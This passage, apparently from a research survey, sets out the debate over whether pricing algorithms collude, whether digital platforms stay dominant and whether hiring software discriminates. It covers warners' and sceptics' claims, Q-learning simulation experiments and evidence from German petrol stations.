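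Barocas and Selbst thought that the law could not deal well with accurate proxies. Suppose a warehouse considers only applicants who live within five miles, and that 60 of 100 white applicants do but only 30 of 100 black applicants. The black pass rate is half the white one, well below the four-fifths mark. The warehouse has records showing that people who live nearby stay longer, and that it needs people to stay. Its test predicts something that matters for the job, and the law does not require the prediction to be perfect. The applicants now need a fairer test that works as well, but leaving out distance would make the predictions worse. Barocas and Selbst described such models as "too good" and thought that existing law could, at least in theory, deal with inaccurate ones more easily.

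Large datasets make the employer's defence even easier. Federal guidelines let an employer justify a test by showing a statistically significant link with job performance. With a million records, even a trivial link will usually be significant. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, an article in the South Carolina Law Review, proposed that courts instead ask whether relying on the link is reasonable.

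Barocas and Selbst said that hiring software could reduce prejudice, and that tools which looked beyond formal credentials had already made some workforces more diverse. They also doubted that many employers would use software to hide deliberate discrimination, because this was already hard to prove without it. They based their warnings on how the software works and did not measure how often it discriminated in practice.

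In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst concluded that better intentions would not be enough and that the law needed a new understanding of discrimination. Cathy O'Neil had recommended an early version in a 2014 post of the same title on her blog, mathbabe. *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, a reply written as a fictional court's judgment, accepted the problem but was slightly more optimistic about accurate models that disadvantage some people.

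Other warners wrote for a wider public and said less about legal doctrine. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), O'Neil described models that are secret, affect very many people and do serious damage. She was especially worried about feedback loops, in which a bad score causes the outcome it predicted. For instance, when employers reject an applicant for a poor credit record, she falls further behind on her debts. Virginia Eubanks, in *Automating Inequality* (2018), reported on systems that decided who received welfare, housing or a visit from child protection officers in three parts of the United States. She argued that poor people were the first to face such systems and the least able to challenge them. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) started from a Google search for "black girls" that returned pornography.

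Two US government reports in 2016 gave milder versions of the warning. In January, FTC staff described how errors and gaps in data could shut people out of jobs and credit, but reminded companies that credit reporting and equal opportunity laws already covered many uses of data. In May, the White House warned that badly designed systems could build in past discrimination and said that well-designed ones could reduce it. The FTC staff were closer to the Sceptics than to O'Neil on whether existing law would be enough.

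### The predictions as testable claims

None of the warners in the table below predicted how much prices would rise or how many applicants would lose out. Their most cautious predictions were about self-learning programs, and their most confident were about platforms and gaps in the law.

| Warner | Wording | How firmly | What would bear it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezrachi and Stucke, 2020 | Shared pricing software "could nonetheless undermine competition" | Possible | Competitors that share a supplier charge more than similar firms that do not |
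| Ezrachi and Stucke, 2020 | Software "will likely push some markets" into tacit collusion | Likely, in some markets | Prices rise after rivals separately adopt software, without any contact |
| Ezrachi and Stucke, 2020 | Better technology "may eventually enable self-learning algorithms" to find the most profitable price and collude | Possible, at some point | Self-taught programs keep prices high in a real market |
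| Ezrachi and Stucke, 2020 | Higher prices, with "antitrust enforcers powerless to intervene" | Possible | Proven harm that enforcers could not stop under existing law |
| OECD, 2017 | Algorithms "expand the grey area between unlawful explicit collusion and lawful tacit collusion" | One of the main risks | Cases about software in which courts or agencies cannot easily say whether there was an agreement |
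| OECD, 2017 | They "could make collusive strategies stable in virtually any market structure" | Possible, if markets change enough | Collusion through software in markets with many sellers |
| Khan, 2016 | Platform markets "will yield to dominance by a small number of firms" | Certain | The leading platforms of 2016 still dominate their markets |
| Khan, 2016 | A predatory pricing suit against a platform would be "almost impossible to win" | Nearly certain | Nobody wins one while the recoupment rule stands |
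| Khan, 2016 | "the markets expect Amazon and Uber to recoup these losses" | Inferred from what investors paid | Both earn large profits by charging customers, sellers or drivers more |
| Barocas and Selbst, 2015 | Unintentional discrimination is "likely to be far more common" than deliberate discrimination by software | Likely | Most proven cases of biased software involve no intent |
| Barocas and Selbst, 2015 | Accurate proxies are "not a problem that disparate impact doctrine handles cleanly" | Firm | Applicants lose, or never bring, cases against accurate models |
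| Barocas and Selbst, 2016 | A solution "will require a wholesale reexamination" of what discrimination means | Certain | Old legal tests fail, and only a new definition works |
| mathbabe, 2014 | "our laws are not equipped" | Certain | Discriminatory software escapes the laws in force at the time |

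## What the sceptics predicted

The sceptics expected algorithmic harms to be rare, or expected judges and agencies to handle them under existing rules. They rarely claimed that algorithms were harmless. On collusion, Klein (2020), in *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion*, summarised their case in three claims: hardly any cases existed, current law could handle those that did, and the kinds of collusion that the law might miss were still science fiction. Klein, an economist whose own experiments had produced collusion between programs, set out these claims to dispute them.

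### Why programs might fail to collude

Competitors who want to keep prices high have to settle on a price and then stop one another from undercutting it. Fast software helps prevent undercutting, but the sceptics thought that settling on a price was harder and that software did little to help with it.

The two petrol stations that would charge €1.52 a litre under hard competition show why. When each can match a price cut within the hour, they could hold any price from €1.53 to €1.60 indefinitely, because all of these earn both stations more than competing does. They could also punish a price-cutter with low prices for an hour, a day or a week. Two owners who can telephone each other will pick one of these arrangements, but two programs that cannot communicate have to arrive at the same one by guesswork.

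The economists Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis made this objection in slides for a 2017 conference. Ezrachi and Stucke had joked that two artificial neural networks would meet a Nash equilibrium online and form a silent friendship within milliseconds. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice.) Kühn and Tadelis replied that the networks would meet an endless range of equilibria and react, at unbelievable speed, with "huh?"

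Schwalbe (2018), in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion*, supported the objection with research from two fields. Experiments with human players showed that exchanging information was vital to collusion in markets with more than two firms. Computer scientists had taught programs to communicate, but only in limited ways. Schwalbe concluded that algorithmic collusion was much harder than lawyers had often assumed and "not a particularly relevant competitive concern at present". The words "at present" limit this judgement to 2018. He also listed legal problems that would remain if collusion did occur, such as who would be liable and how to audit the software.

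Ezrachi and Stucke answered that courts and agencies had long seen prices stay high in concentrated markets with no sign of contact between the firms. If companies could not collude without communicating, a judge could treat lasting parallel prices as evidence of a secret agreement, which neither American nor EU law allows. This is a good argument about human managers, who may recognise a sensible price after twenty years in their industry, but it does not show that a program would recognise one.

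Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, later made the sceptics' point from a computer scientist's perspective. To co-operate, a program needs a model of its rival, but the rival's behaviour depends on its own model of the program, and so on. Dorner thought that people who study algorithmic collusion often treat this problem as trivial. But he expected the obstacles to shrink over time, since people manage to co-operate in many kinds of situations.

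The law professor Nicolas Petit called the new literature "the closest ever our field came to science-fiction" in a two-page editorial, *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Later writers quoted this as a dismissal, but Petit also said that the scenarios were a lot of fun and gave researchers fascinating hypotheses. Margrethe Vestager, who was not a sceptic, also used the phrase science fiction about automated systems reaching a meeting of minds, and added that officials had to be ready for the day it became reality.

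Petit's editorial mostly lists points that people warning about pricing software had left out. Software can also disrupt collusion. If a seller quotes every customer a different price, each sale is a separate bargain that rivals cannot easily observe or punish. With 1,000 customers and a new price every hour, two shops would have to coordinate on 24,000 prices a day. Competitors' programs will probably differ, as their costs and market shares do, which makes tacit collusion harder. Business customers can resist too. Petit doubted that carmakers, which had recently shown in the diesel emissions scandal how well they understood software, would let their suppliers' programs exploit them. Companies that fear fines have a reason to design their pricing programs to comply with competition law.

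The British economist Mike Walker made a similar point about personalised prices at a meeting in April 2018, according to Majumdar (2018), and concluded that the question remained open. Customers could still be harmed, because a seller who can work out what each person is willing to pay can charge that much without colluding. Petit accepted that competition authorities might have grounds to act against this.

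Petit also found the anecdotes behind the warnings unconvincing. The most popular was about *The Making of a Fly*, a book whose price two sellers' pricing programs pushed above $23 million on Amazon. He pointed out that customers sometimes make bad deals even in very competitive markets, so a single absurd price is not evidence of market power.

### Existing law and "a guy named Bob"

The best-known claim that existing law would cope came from Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the FTC, in a speech in New York in May 2017. *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?* (Ohlhausen, 2017) opens with the example of a desert town in 1970 that has three petrol stations and no others within 150 miles. Every Monday morning, one owner raises his price by five cents at six and lowers it again at ten. If the others eventually follow him and all three keep the higher price, nobody has broken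 the law.

Ohlhausen then supposed that the owners had binoculars and could read one another's signs from their offices. Binoculars would make it easier to match prices, but no one would ban them, and she viewed a single company's pricing software the same way. She expected such silent coordination to break down often, for instance where products or costs differ or where customers buy rarely. She relied mainly on the government's power to block mergers to keep markets from becoming as concentrated as the desert town in her example.

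Ohlhausen also saw nothing new in programs that signal to one another secretly. Competitors had used telephones for this, and airlines had used a shared fare database in the 1990s. She said that the enforcers and the court had little trouble understanding the airlines' conduct, but that case ended in a settlement, so the precedent is weaker than she made it sound. She admitted that hidden agreements are hard to find. The Justice Department's answer was leniency for the first cartel member to confess, and since 1997 it had imposed about $11 billion in criminal fines for price-fixing. Leniency can only work on people who know that they belong to a cartel, so it would do nothing about separate programs that had learned to keep prices high.

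Her most quoted passage dealt with hub-and-spoke arrangements. For example, competing firms might each give their confidential pricing strategy to the same software company, which then sets prices to suit the whole industry. She suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob is not allowed to collect everyone's price plans and tell them all what to charge, a program probably isn't either.

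The test works well for that example, but that is the easiest case. It is less helpful for a Bob who uses only public prices, or whose clients do not know that he advises their rivals. In the case that most worried those who gave the warnings, each company has its own Bob, and the Bobs watch one another and keep prices high without speaking. This is clearly lawful under Ohlhausen's test. Ezrachi and Stucke had never denied this, but they objected to the law allowing it.

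Klein thought the comparison with Bob overlooked how software changes the job. Companies that automate their prices need to talk less, so they leave fewer emails like those used to convict the poster sellers. But software may also make enforcement easier. When people collude tacitly, a judge has no workable order to give, and nobody can inspect Bob's reasoning. An investigator can, at least in principle, examine a program's pricing strategy, and a court could then forbid particular strategies. If so, the sceptics' main reason for leaving tacit collusion alone is weaker for software than for people.

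The sceptics also argued that there was very little to enforce against. In *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law*, Schrepel reported in 2020 that Google Scholar listed 141 articles on "algorithmic collusion" since the start of 2017, while a legal database contained no cases that used the phrase. The database had 13 cases that mentioned both algorithms and section 1 of the Sherman Act, and hardly any of those concerned collusion by algorithm. Schrepel attributed the subject's popularity to publication bias, called algorithmic collusion "old wine in new bottles", and advised agencies to spend their money on harm they could already measure.

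Klein replied that if software made collusion easy, the lack of cases was itself suspicious. RepricerExpress, for example, openly told Amazon sellers that it could help them detect and avoid price wars, which is legal and so would never produce a case. Schrepel also applied his own standard unevenly. In the same article, he urged agencies to study collusion through blockchains, shared databases that no single user can alter or stop. He expected competition law to be mostly ineffective against such collusion, but conceded that nobody had measured how common it was.

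Some participants worried more about the harm that acting early could do than about whether the warnings were right. Salil Mehra, who had warned about the robo-seller, also wrote in Competition Policy International's *The Algorithms Have Landed!* (2017), a collection of short articles, that overzealous prosecution could discourage software that lowers costs and makes markets work better. In his speech to the FTC hearing, *Competition and Consumer Protection Implications of Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Predictive Analytics*, Hoffman (2018) criticised people who argued that AI should be regulated because nobody understood it. He called this "terrible competition policy", though perhaps suitable for a regulator of one industry. He still thought software might reach high prices faster than people do and sustain them longer.

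The French and German competition authorities, the Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt, took a position between the two camps in *Algorithms and Competition* (2019). They said they could not tell in general whether algorithms made collusion more stable, because this depended on the market. They saw no new legal difficulty in cases where people had already agreed on prices and used software to carry out the plan.

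The authorities discussed shared suppliers in more detail than Ohlhausen did. Two hotels might buy software that calculates prices by the same method, or they might feed their bookings into a common pool of data. The authorities thought a supplier who aligned competitors' prices through the software itself would probably restrict competition "by object", which in EU law means nobody has to prove the effect on customers. The competitors' liability would depend largely on whether they knew what the supplier was doing or could reasonably have foreseen it.

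The authorities reviewed the laboratory experiments on programs that companies develop separately and called it an open question whether collusion could arise "by chance" in real market conditions. A program that only tracks and responds to rivals' public prices might well be lawful. They concluded that the law had been sufficient for the situations they considered and that it was too early to say whether it would need to change.

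"Existing law will cope" can therefore mean two things. Ohlhausen meant that the law already banned what it ought to ban and rightly left the rest alone. Sethi (2026) goes further in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, arguing that antitrust law already covers tacit collusion by algorithm because the reasons for tolerating it among people do not apply to software. If Sethi is right, both Ohlhausen and the warners were wrong about the law.

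### Platforms that could lose their lead

In September 2017, in *Antitrust Enforcement in the Digital Age*, Ohlhausen (2017) called it "uncertain" that the large technology companies then in the lead would keep their advantages. When AOL, the dominant provider of dial-up internet access, planned to merge with Time Warner, many people feared that it would favour Time Warner's films and news. By 2017 hardly anyone mentioned the merger, or the hold that Microsoft and Intel had once had on desktop computing. She said regulators cannot predict the future and should see evidence that these markets had lost their dynamism before trying to restructure them.

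Microsoft is a doubtful example of a monopoly fading by itself. The US government sued the company in 1998, and in 2001 an appeals court held that it had illegally protected its monopoly. In the same speech, Ohlhausen praised that ruling as proof that existing law works on technology companies. If the lawsuit gave newcomers room to grow, Microsoft's decline is evidence that enforcement works.

Ohlhausen defended the recoupment rule that Khan had attacked. She argued that it obliges an enforcer to find whatever would stop rivals from coming back. She agreed that network effects could keep rivals out and said that the FTC routinely looked for them. In 2017 it had sued to block a merger between DraftKings and FanDuel, which ran online fantasy sports contests where more players meant bigger prizes. The companies argued that their industry was too new for the usual standards, but they abandoned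 the merger. Khan's complaint, however, was about restraining companies that are already dominant, which is harder than blocking a merger.

The economists David Evans and Richard Schmalensee, who wrote *Matchmakers* (2016), a book about platforms, supplied the theory behind Ohlhausen's optimism. They argued that network effects protect a company less than people suppose, because many users belong to several platforms at once and network effects also work in reverse. If half the users of a 100-person messaging app leave, the number of pairs it connects falls from 4,950 to 1,225, a loss of about three quarters. MySpace, once the leading social network, had already lost that position quickly.

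In *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (2018), Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that data has diminishing returns, as labour and machinery do. A pollster, for example, has to question four times as many people to halve the margin of error. A search engine with ten times as many queries as its rival may thus be only slightly better. Google had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though the statistical point holds regardless.

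Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, in *Can Big Data Protect a Firm from Competition?* (2015), asked whether data is valuable, rare, and hard to copy or replace, the usual conditions for a lasting business advantage. They thought large collections of data generally did not meet these conditions, because customers leave similar traces with many companies and data is worth little without people who can use it. Airbnb, Uber and Tinder had all succeeded against established firms with far more data. But none of the three had displaced Google, Amazon or Facebook, and Khan used Uber to argue the opposite.

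Petit's *Big Tech and the Digital Economy* (2020) made the sceptics' case at book length. He described the large technology companies as "moligopolists", firms that look like monopolists in their main business but compete with one another over new products. Google leads in search, for instance, but competes with Amazon and Microsoft for cloud computing customers. On this view, a company that stops innovating can lose everything to the next technology, so its current market share is a poor measure of the pressure it is under. But competition over the next market does not necessarily help people who are paying too much in the current one. For example, an advertiser with no good alternative to Google search gains nothing from Google's rivalry with Amazon in cloud computing.

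The sceptics also argued from history. According to *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia*, an article from the International Center for Law & Economics, the press had been pessimistic and enforcers eager to act in every wave of new technology since oil, railways and steel. This pattern would be stronger evidence if officials had never intervened. But they broke up Standard Oil in 1911, so what later happened in the oil industry cannot show that the alarm was mistaken.

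### Discrimination that leaves a record

The most developed reply to warnings about algorithmic discrimination was *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, and the law professor Cass Sunstein. They accepted that algorithms could discriminate, for much the same reasons Barocas and Selbst had given. But they argued that a biased program should be compared with the person who would usually make the decision instead, and that people are harder to investigate.

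Some sceptics argued that discrimination could be easier to detect in a program than in a manager. A manager who rejects a woman for a job can say that she seemed less committed than the other candidates, and may even believe it. Nobody can rerun the interview with a man who gives the same answers. If a program rejected her, an investigator could change "women's chess club" to "chess club" on her application and see whether the score changes. The investigator could also check whether the training data contained few women, or whether the employer had the program predict something that puts women at a disadvantage.

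All this depends on the employer keeping the program and its data and having to hand them over, so Kleinberg and his co-authors wanted rules requiring both. They did not expect the benefits without such rules. They were unusual sceptics because they agreed with the warners that governments had to act, but they expected that with the right safeguards algorithms could leave disadvantaged groups better off than human judgement did.

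A plaintiff who finds the cause of a disparity may still lose. A warehouse that considers only applicants who live nearby could disclose complete records of its hiring software and still win, because living nearby does predict who will stay in the job. Better records help most against careless or hidden discrimination and least against the accurate proxies that troubled Barocas and Selbst.

### The sceptics' claims in testable form

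Many of these claims are compatible with the warnings. Schwalbe wrote about 2018, while Ezrachi and Stucke thought that self-learning programs "may eventually" collude, so both could be right. Both sides also agreed that the law covered competitors who knowingly coordinated through a shared supplier. They disagreed most directly about platforms, and about whether silent coordination by software would be common enough to matter.

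| Sceptic | Claim | How firmly | What would bear it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwalbe, 2018 | Algorithmic collusion is "not a particularly relevant competitive concern at present" | Firm, but only for 2018 | Studies of markets around that year find no self-taught programs keeping prices high |
| Kühn and Tadelis, 2017 | Coordination problems are "hard to solve without communication" | Firm | In real markets, separate programs rarely keep prices high unless the firms also communicate |
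| Petit, 2017 | Individually priced sales are "incompatible with tacit collusion" | Firm in theory | Rivals that quote each customer a separate price go on undercutting one another |
| Ohlhausen, May 2017 | Algorithms raise issues "well within the existing canon" | Firm | Courts decide cases about pricing software without new laws |
| Ohlhausen, May 2017 | What Bob may not do, an algorithm "probably" may not do | Probable | Courts hold that competitors broke the law by pooling confidential data through a software supplier |
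| Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt, 2019 | Current law "allows competition authorities to address possible competitive concerns" | Firm for the situations considered so far | No European authority has to drop a case of proven harm because Article 101 does not cover it |
| Schrepel, 2020 | "The law will respond to relevant issues in due course" | Certain, with no date | By December 2026, enforcers can stop the harms that researchers have measured |
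| Ohlhausen, September 2017 | It is "uncertain" that the leading firms will keep their advantages | A doubt, not a forecast | At least some of the leaders of 2017 lose their main markets |
| Ohlhausen, September 2017 | "today's antitrust can confront meaningful competitive harm" | Firm | Enforcers win cases against dominant platforms under existing law, and the remedies restore competition |
| Evans and Schmalensee, 2016 | Network effects do not guarantee a lasting lead | Firm | A newcomer overtakes an established platform that has strong network effects |
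| Varian, 2018; Lambrecht and Tucker, 2015 | Having more data seldom protects a firm by itself | Firm | Newcomers with much less data match the leaders' quality and win their customers |
| Petit, 2020 | The large technology firms compete hard with one another | Firm | They take users or revenue from one another's main businesses |
| Kleinberg and co-authors, 2018 | Properly regulated algorithms make discrimination easier to detect | Firm, if the rules exist | Where the law requires records, investigators prove bias that they could not have proved against a human decision-maker |
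| Kleinberg and co-authors, 2018 | With safeguards, algorithms can reduce discrimination | Possible | Regulated software produces smaller unjustified gaps between groups than the people it replaced |

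## Did pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high?

Economists could test part of this dispute without company data. They wrote pricing programs, let them compete in simulated markets and watched where prices settled. Most of the programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method from 1989.

### How Q-learning chooses a price

A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates. Each row stands for a situation, such as "both petrol stations charged €1.60 yesterday", and each column for a price the program could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of all the profit, now and later, that will follow from charging that price in that situation. The program starts with rough guesses and repeats four steps:

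1. It finds the row for the current situation.
2. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to see what happens. It does this less and less often as time passes.
3. It observes its profit and the new situation.
4. It moves the estimate for the price it has just tried part of the way towards the new evidence.

The fourth step follows a formula:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

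The learning rate, α, is the weight on new evidence. The discount factor, δ, is the weight on future profit relative to profit today. Suppose a station's program estimates that charging €1.60 is worth €9,000 when both stations charged €1.60 yesterday. Today the station earns €500, and the best estimate for tomorrow's situation is €10,000. If α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, the new estimate is 0.85 × 9,000 + 0.15 × (500 + 0.95 × 10,000), or €9,150.

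These steps include no rule for co-operation or punishment, and the rival's price matters only as part of the situation. The method is slow because each round changes a single cell, and the program has to visit every cell many times. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells.

### The 2020 experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two pricing programs in a market for similar but not identical products. The firm with the lower price sold more but did not win every customer, and some customers bought nothing if both prices were high. The programs had no information about demand and could not communicate. Each could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level, and could base its choice only on the last round. Each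 experiment had 1,000 sessions, each ending when neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

To measure the outcome, the economists calculated a profit gain:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

Here π is the average profit per firm, πN is the profit when each firm picks its best price for that round, and πM is the profit when the firms price like a monopolist. A gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Suppose the market has 1,000 customers and each product costs €1 to supply. Competing firms charge about €1.47 and earn about €223 each per round, while firms that price like a monopolist charge about €1.93 and earn about €337. If the programs earn €320, the gain is (320 − 223) / (337 − 223), which is about 0.85, or 85 per cent.

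Calvano and colleagues tested pricing algorithms with 10,000 combinations of learning rate and how quickly the algorithms stopped trying random prices. The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a badly trained program might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. So the economists took programs that had finished learning and forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both then raised their prices again, usually within five to seven rounds. For example, when both had settled on a price of 1.78, the rival responded to a cut of any size by dropping its price to about 1.54. This punishment made the original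 cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish price cuts, set almost competitive prices.

This partly answers Kühn and Tadelis, who had expected programs to have trouble settling on one of the many possible arrangements. The programs did settle on one, but it differed from session to session. In just over a quarter of sessions, both firms ended up charging the same constant price. In the rest, they charged different prices from each other or repeated a short cycle of prices.

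Collusion weakened as the market became more complicated, but it did not disappear. In one standard setting the gain fell from 85 per cent with two sellers to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. It stayed at 70 per cent or more when demand varied at random, and fell below 60 per cent when a competitor kept entering and leaving the market.

### Would real companies get the same result?

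The most obvious objection is that the programs needed about 850,000 rounds of practice. Calvano and colleagues replied that profits began to rise well before the programs finished learning, and that a company could train its program in a simulation first. To test the second reply, they paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, so most of what a program had learned was useful only with its old partner. The new pairs then recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original time. But Eschenbaum and colleagues reported in 2022 that Q-learning programs did not price collusively once they left the environment in which they had trained.

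The market was also very simple. Calvano and colleagues added complications such as extra sellers and unpredictable demand one at a time, but a real market has all of them at once.

A third objection is that some high prices in these experiments come from coincidence. Suppose two programs without memory both happen to try a high price. Both earn well and raise their profit estimates for that price. Later one tries a low price and gains, the other soon does the same, and both earn little. Both then lower their estimates for the low price and return to the high one at about the same time. Each program's estimates link profit only to its own price, although the profit depends on both programs changing prices together. Economists call this spurious collusion, and it lasts only while the programs keep changing prices together and rarely try other prices.

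Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let two pricing programs update their prices at different times. Programs without memory then stopped colluding. Programs given only their rival's average price since their own last update colluded when most updates coincided, but programs given their rival's current price colluded regardless of timing. German petrol stations publish every price change and Amazon gives sellers its current prices, so the objection that collusion depends on simultaneous updates is weakest for the two markets that worried people most.

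Critics also question whether the programs are really punishing rivals for cutting prices. Epivent and Lambin found that Q-learning programs respond in the same way to price rises as to price cuts. Abada and Lambin blamed the high prices on too little experimentation, although Calvano and colleagues found that profit gains tended to be largest when the programs experimented widely. Abada and colleagues found that more advanced programs earned more than Q-learning programs, and did so without colluding. If that is generally true, a company has no reason to buy the kind that colludes.

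Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, examined the theory that sellers can drift into high prices by ignoring their competitors. They proved that prices fall to the competitive level if such sellers experiment enough with their prices. If they experiment too little, prices can settle almost anywhere between the competitive and collusive levels. Sellers earn more if they take competitors' prices into account, so all of them have a reason to do so, and the market becomes competitive once they do. Every seller in the model chooses the best price for the next round only, so the proof does not cover programs that keep prices high to increase later profits.

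### Compared with people

People colluded tacitly before they had software, so the question is whether programs do it more. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared the prices set by Q-learning programs and human volunteers in the same simple market. Two programs kept prices higher than two people did, while a person and a program kept them about as high as two people. With three sellers, a market with one program was more competitive than a market with only people. Prices could exceed those in all-human markets when most sellers used a program, especially when the people had little experience.

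Werner decided who used a program in these sessions. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 volunteers either set prices themselves or could choose to use a program that could already collude. Some of those with the choice could hand over all their pricing, and others could get the program's recommendation and override it. Between 45 and 86 per cent chose to use the program, depending on the round and the terms. By the last game, prices in both of these groups were lower than in the group without a program, because people kept overriding and undercutting it.

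This is good evidence that a collusive program does not guarantee collusion. But real managers may interfere less. Software developers say that a large majority of their clients let the program run without human intervention (Clark and Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2023).

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in a working paper also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had the prices of every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018, but no list of the stations that used the software. They looked for stations that suddenly began to change their prices more often, change them by different amounts or respond faster to rivals, and counted a station as a user if at least two of these changes came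 within four weeks. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in mid-2017.

A simple comparison of users and non-users could mislead, since well-managed stations may both buy software and earn more. The economists therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of its stations would do so. They reasoned that head office makes adoption cheaper for all its stations, regardless of conditions at any one of them. This method is reasonable, but its estimate of the software's effect would include the effects of anything else that head office changed at the same time.

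Margins at fuel stations that adopted pricing software rose by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9 per cent. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change, so better demand prediction probably does not fully explain the increase. In places with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but they were about 38 per cent higher where both did than where neither did.

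These figures changed between versions. A draft listed under Assad's name in 2020 gave 28 per cent for pairs of stations that both adopted. In the version that Clark and Ershov summarised in 2023, the economists tested different habits, counted about 20 per cent of stations as users and estimated an average rise of roughly 15 per cent, or almost 40 per cent where all two or three local stations adopted. The article that Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) published in the *Journal of Political Economy* has the same pattern, with higher margins in these small markets only if every station adopts. The pattern is more reliable than any one percentage.

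Some of the evidence points to autonomous collusion. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The programs may have needed that time to learn, but managers might also take a year to find the rule that works best. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise. However, an ordinary price-matching rule would also match cuts at once.

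The economists also do not know whether neighbouring stations bought their software from the same company. If they did, the supplier may have been the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement, or its product may have treated every client alike. Clark and Ershov wanted competition authorities to find out by conducting a census of petrol pricing software. They knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software firm. The German study thus shows that competition softened after rivals adopted software, but autonomous collusion, fast price rules or shared software could each explain this.

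### Online shops, Amazon and rents

Prices can also rise without collusion if some sellers change them faster than others. Suppose one online shop updates its prices every hour and its competitor does so once a week. The slower shop gains little by cutting its price, because the faster one will undercut it within an hour. It therefore charges a high price, and the faster shop charges slightly less. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found this kind of effect among online retailers of medicines. Lee (2026), *Who Leads and Who Collects*, summarises their result as higher prices for all sellers when only some have faster technology. Fast price rules can soften competition in this way without the programs learning anything or either shop punishing the other.

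Leon Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon that were consistent with tacit collusion. Sellers there commonly use tools that follow rules the sellers set, such as "match the lowest price". These tools are closer to the predictable agent that Ezrachi and Stucke described than to programs that teach themselves.

Experiments help explain how such simple rules can raise prices. *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Miklós-Thal and Tucker, 2024) describes a two-week game in which business students competed in markets of three sellers. In some markets the students had to enter every price by hand, while in others they could also use rules to match, undercut or exceed a competitor's price. Average prices were above the competitive level in both, but closer to the monopoly level where rules were available, and the difference grew in the second week. The students knew that competitors' rules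 would follow any price cut, and they set minimum prices to stop successive cuts. The experiment was small, and about 35 per cent of the students who could use rules still set prices by hand.

Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) found in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* that the design of the pricing tool also affects prices. Their volunteers built pricing rules on a screen modelled on commercial products for Amazon sellers. Most of the features they added to the tool, such as a warning about price wars, raised prices. Prices were highest when the tool offered a ready-made rule that copied the competitor's last price. A software company may have good reason to add such features, because clients who avoid price wars earn more and keep paying for the software.

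Calder-Wang and Kim reported in 2024 that pricing software for rented housing had both harmful and beneficial effects on competition. This is evidence about shared software, since competing landlords can use the same supplier. A shared program may fit rents more closely to demand, which can fill empty flats in a slump, but it may also lead landlords to price as a group. Tenants and hotel guests have sued over such software, alleging that competitors gave private data to one pricing company and accepted the prices it recommended (American Antitrust Institute, 2025).

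### Why better predictions can break up collusion

Miklós-Thal and Tucker also argued that software can make collusion harder if its main use is to predict demand. Tucker has consulted for many technology companies and had sided with the sceptics in the debate about data and monopoly, but their argument rests on a mathematical model and can be checked with the example of the two petrol stations.

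On an ordinary day, a station that undercuts the shared price of €1.60 by a cent gains €400, as before. Suppose that one day in ten is a festival, when the town buys four times as much petrol and undercutting gains €1,600. If the rival responds with two days of low prices starting the next day, the price-cutter loses about €1,040 on average. A station that cannot predict the festival expects to gain €520 from undercutting on a random day, so it leaves the price alone. If software predicts the festival, a station gains more by undercutting that day than it expects to lose afterwards, and the unspoken arrangement breaks down. The stations could save it only by charging less than €1.60 on festival days.

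Software that forecasts demand can weaken collusion, because a seller that expects a surge in demand, such as a festival crowd, may profit by undercutting its rivals. This effect is weaker when rivals can respond within minutes, since the seller then has little time to gain from the lower price. Customers do not always benefit, because better forecasts also let sellers charge more when demand is high. Software that mainly follows competitors' prices can instead strengthen collusion.

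### Pricing by language models

The debate of 2016 to 2020 was about programs that either followed fixed rules or learned from scratch. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and take instructions in ordinary words, are a third kind. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated Calvano's two-seller experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 setting each firm's price. The instructions told each model to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest collusion or mention that the competitor was a computer. Each model was given the prices from the last 100 rounds and could write notes to use in later rounds.

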